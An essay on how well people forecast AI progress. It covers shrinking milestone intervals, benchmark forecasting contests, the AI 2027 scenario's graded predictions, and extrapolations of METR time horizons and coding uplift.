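Suppose a system starts at zero and gains 10 points of ability a year, and people treat 20, 30, 35 and 37.5 points as milestones. The intervals are 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, even though the pace is constant. Continuing the pattern gives infinitely many milestones, all below 40 points, but the system reaches 40 after 48 months and 41 about five weeks later. Adding a milestone at 25 points changes the intervals to 24, 6, 6, 6 and 3 months, so they no longer halve each time.

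The real tests give equally fragile predictions. GSM8K took 17 months to reach 90%, and GPQA took 10 months to reach its human baseline. If the times kept shrinking by the same ratio, the whole series would last about 41 months, leaving 14 after GPQA. AI would then have passed every possible test by about November 2025, assuming each new test came out as soon as AI passed the previous one. In October 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was still about 25%. If the threshold is 90% for both tests, GPQA took longer than GSM8K, and the same method predicts that each new test will take longer than the one before.

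### Forecasts made before the result

Dated forecasts are another way to judge the pace. A forecaster has to name the test and the date in advance, so nobody can pick milestones afterwards to create a pattern.

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released MATH, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters took part through a platform called Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

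| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. It passed 50% about three years earlier than they expected.

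The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions, and few systems had yet attempted MATH. One commenter pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a prediction without those software limits, and the group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four, even for 2026.

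The size of the error was also partly due to luck. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had announced it a day later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts were more accurate the following year. Steinhardt had registered his own in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, while the best MMLU score was slightly above his median for that test. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

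So MATH scores rose by 19 points in a year without surprising people who had learned from Minerva. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an even better example of fast progress that forecasters predicted. The best score on FrontierMath had been 2% until OpenAI announced o3, which raised it to 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. In the same survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high: 88%, when the actual score was 81%.

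Experts have continued to underestimate progress on some tests. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts had earlier on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

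The LiveCodeBench result, which looks like four years of progress in a few weeks, comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 14% would be about two, so the miss comes to three problems. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The institute's question also counts the best score on any set of problems, which favors lucky results. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about one time in six, if its chances were independent. If five such models took the test, at least one would probably do so.

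### What a surprise shows about the pace

A surprise shows that a forecaster's expectation was wrong, but the pace of progress may not have changed. If AI gains 10 points every year and a forecaster expects 5, the result will surprise the forecaster even though the pace is constant.

| Year | Actual score | Forecast made at the start | Error | Forecast made a year earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
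| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 5 |

She is surprised every year, and her long-range forecast keeps getting worse, even though the pace is steady. Another forecaster, who expects 10 points a year, is right every year. If the pace then rises to 12, he misses by 2 points, which is good evidence that something has changed. Her yearly error grows from 5 points to 7, but we can learn from that only if we know that she had always been wrong by 5.

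Forecasters can also be wrong about the level AI has already reached. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes such an error in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI's time horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that fivefold error equals about nine months of progress, and it can occur without any change in pace. He also raised his forecast for the year's rate of progress, but he did so because he expected more useful AI to speed up AI research.

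Experts have sometimes looked for a speed-up and found only a modest one. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year's progress so far and thought it was somewhat faster than before, but saw no very large jumps. He later had to raise his estimate of AI's effect on research.

### Slower than AI 2027, then ahead of it

The AI Futures Project is unusual because its forecasters first overestimated the pace of progress and later underestimated it. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

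The 65% depends on how the group combined its measures. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical path from the group's model, but 0.66 times when compared with a graph the group had published with a mistake in it. By August 2026 the overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

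These percentages are relative to a scenario in which AI progress is very fast and keeps speeding up. AI could therefore move at only 65% of the scenario's pace and still be accelerating.

After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project calculated in November that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. The blogger Zvi quotes the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that had occurred. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can do all AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

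This is better evidence of a change than another wrong forecast by people who always expect too little progress. But much of the revision comes from one very uncertain estimate for one company. The new figure also covers only AI's effect on research, while the earlier grades covered many other things, including company valuations. Zvi thinks many people were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier. He puts the chance of Lifland's milestone arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

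The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the change was METR's new version of its time horizon, so a forecast can move because the measuring method changed.

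Extrapolating the forecasts themselves would be a mistake. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* estimates that the median expert date for AGI, or human-level general AI, moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. If it kept moving at that rate, the forecast date and the actual date would coincide in mid-2027. But the figures combine forecasts from different groups that define AGI differently, and people can change their minds faster than AI improves.

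### Extending a common scale

Extending a trend on a single test doesn't work for long either. Second Thoughts notes that nobody could forecast how the AI of 2027 would score on tests hard enough for it, because those tests did not exist yet. A common scale such as the time horizon solves that problem, but forecasters still have to choose the slope.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much that choice matters. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast now seemed much too low, and guessed over 100 hours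 instead.

Most of the difference comes from which past trend one extends. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 and applies each of METR's doubling times until the end of 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | about 20 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 40 hours |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 110 hours |

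Cotra's January median was slightly above the first row, and her new guess matches the last. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May is compatible with all three, so she quickly changed her mind, but her January forecast hasn't yet been shown to be wrong.

Others go further and assume that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, put it at 77 days and falling, and predicted a horizon of 60 hours by July 2026. He started from METR's original estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. From there, 60 hours is about two doublings away, so even a constant 77 days gives July. The starting value affects this prediction more than the shrinking does. At the top of METR's confidence interval, Opus 4.6 had already passed 60 hours, while starting from the bottom would move the predicted date to November. Over longer periods, the shrinking matters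 a great deal. If the first doubling took 77 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 770 days.

An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinitely many milestones. Cotra notes that people can usually split a year-long software project into smaller pieces, while a one-hour debugging task is hard to split. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up and coordinate larger projects, its horizon might rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. She doubts that splitting projects this way will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Her colleague Tom suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need, since that may be closer to a task's real difficulty.

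The AI Futures Project has looked for a scale with a clearer end point. It uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. It would take 15 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

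The group got much the same date from this method, a similar one based on revenue and its older one based on time horizons. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the group chose the inputs and admits that it may have leaned toward answers it already expected.

Shrinking intervals can be used to predict the next milestone only if the milestones are equally far apart, or follow some other known spacing, and the ratio between one interval and the next stays the same. Placing the milestones on a common scale removes the need to guess their spacing. The prediction still assumes that equal steps on the scale mean the same thing at levels nobody has tested, and that the chosen trend continues. Infobae reports that METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But METR wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view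 of those limits changed several times during the assessment.
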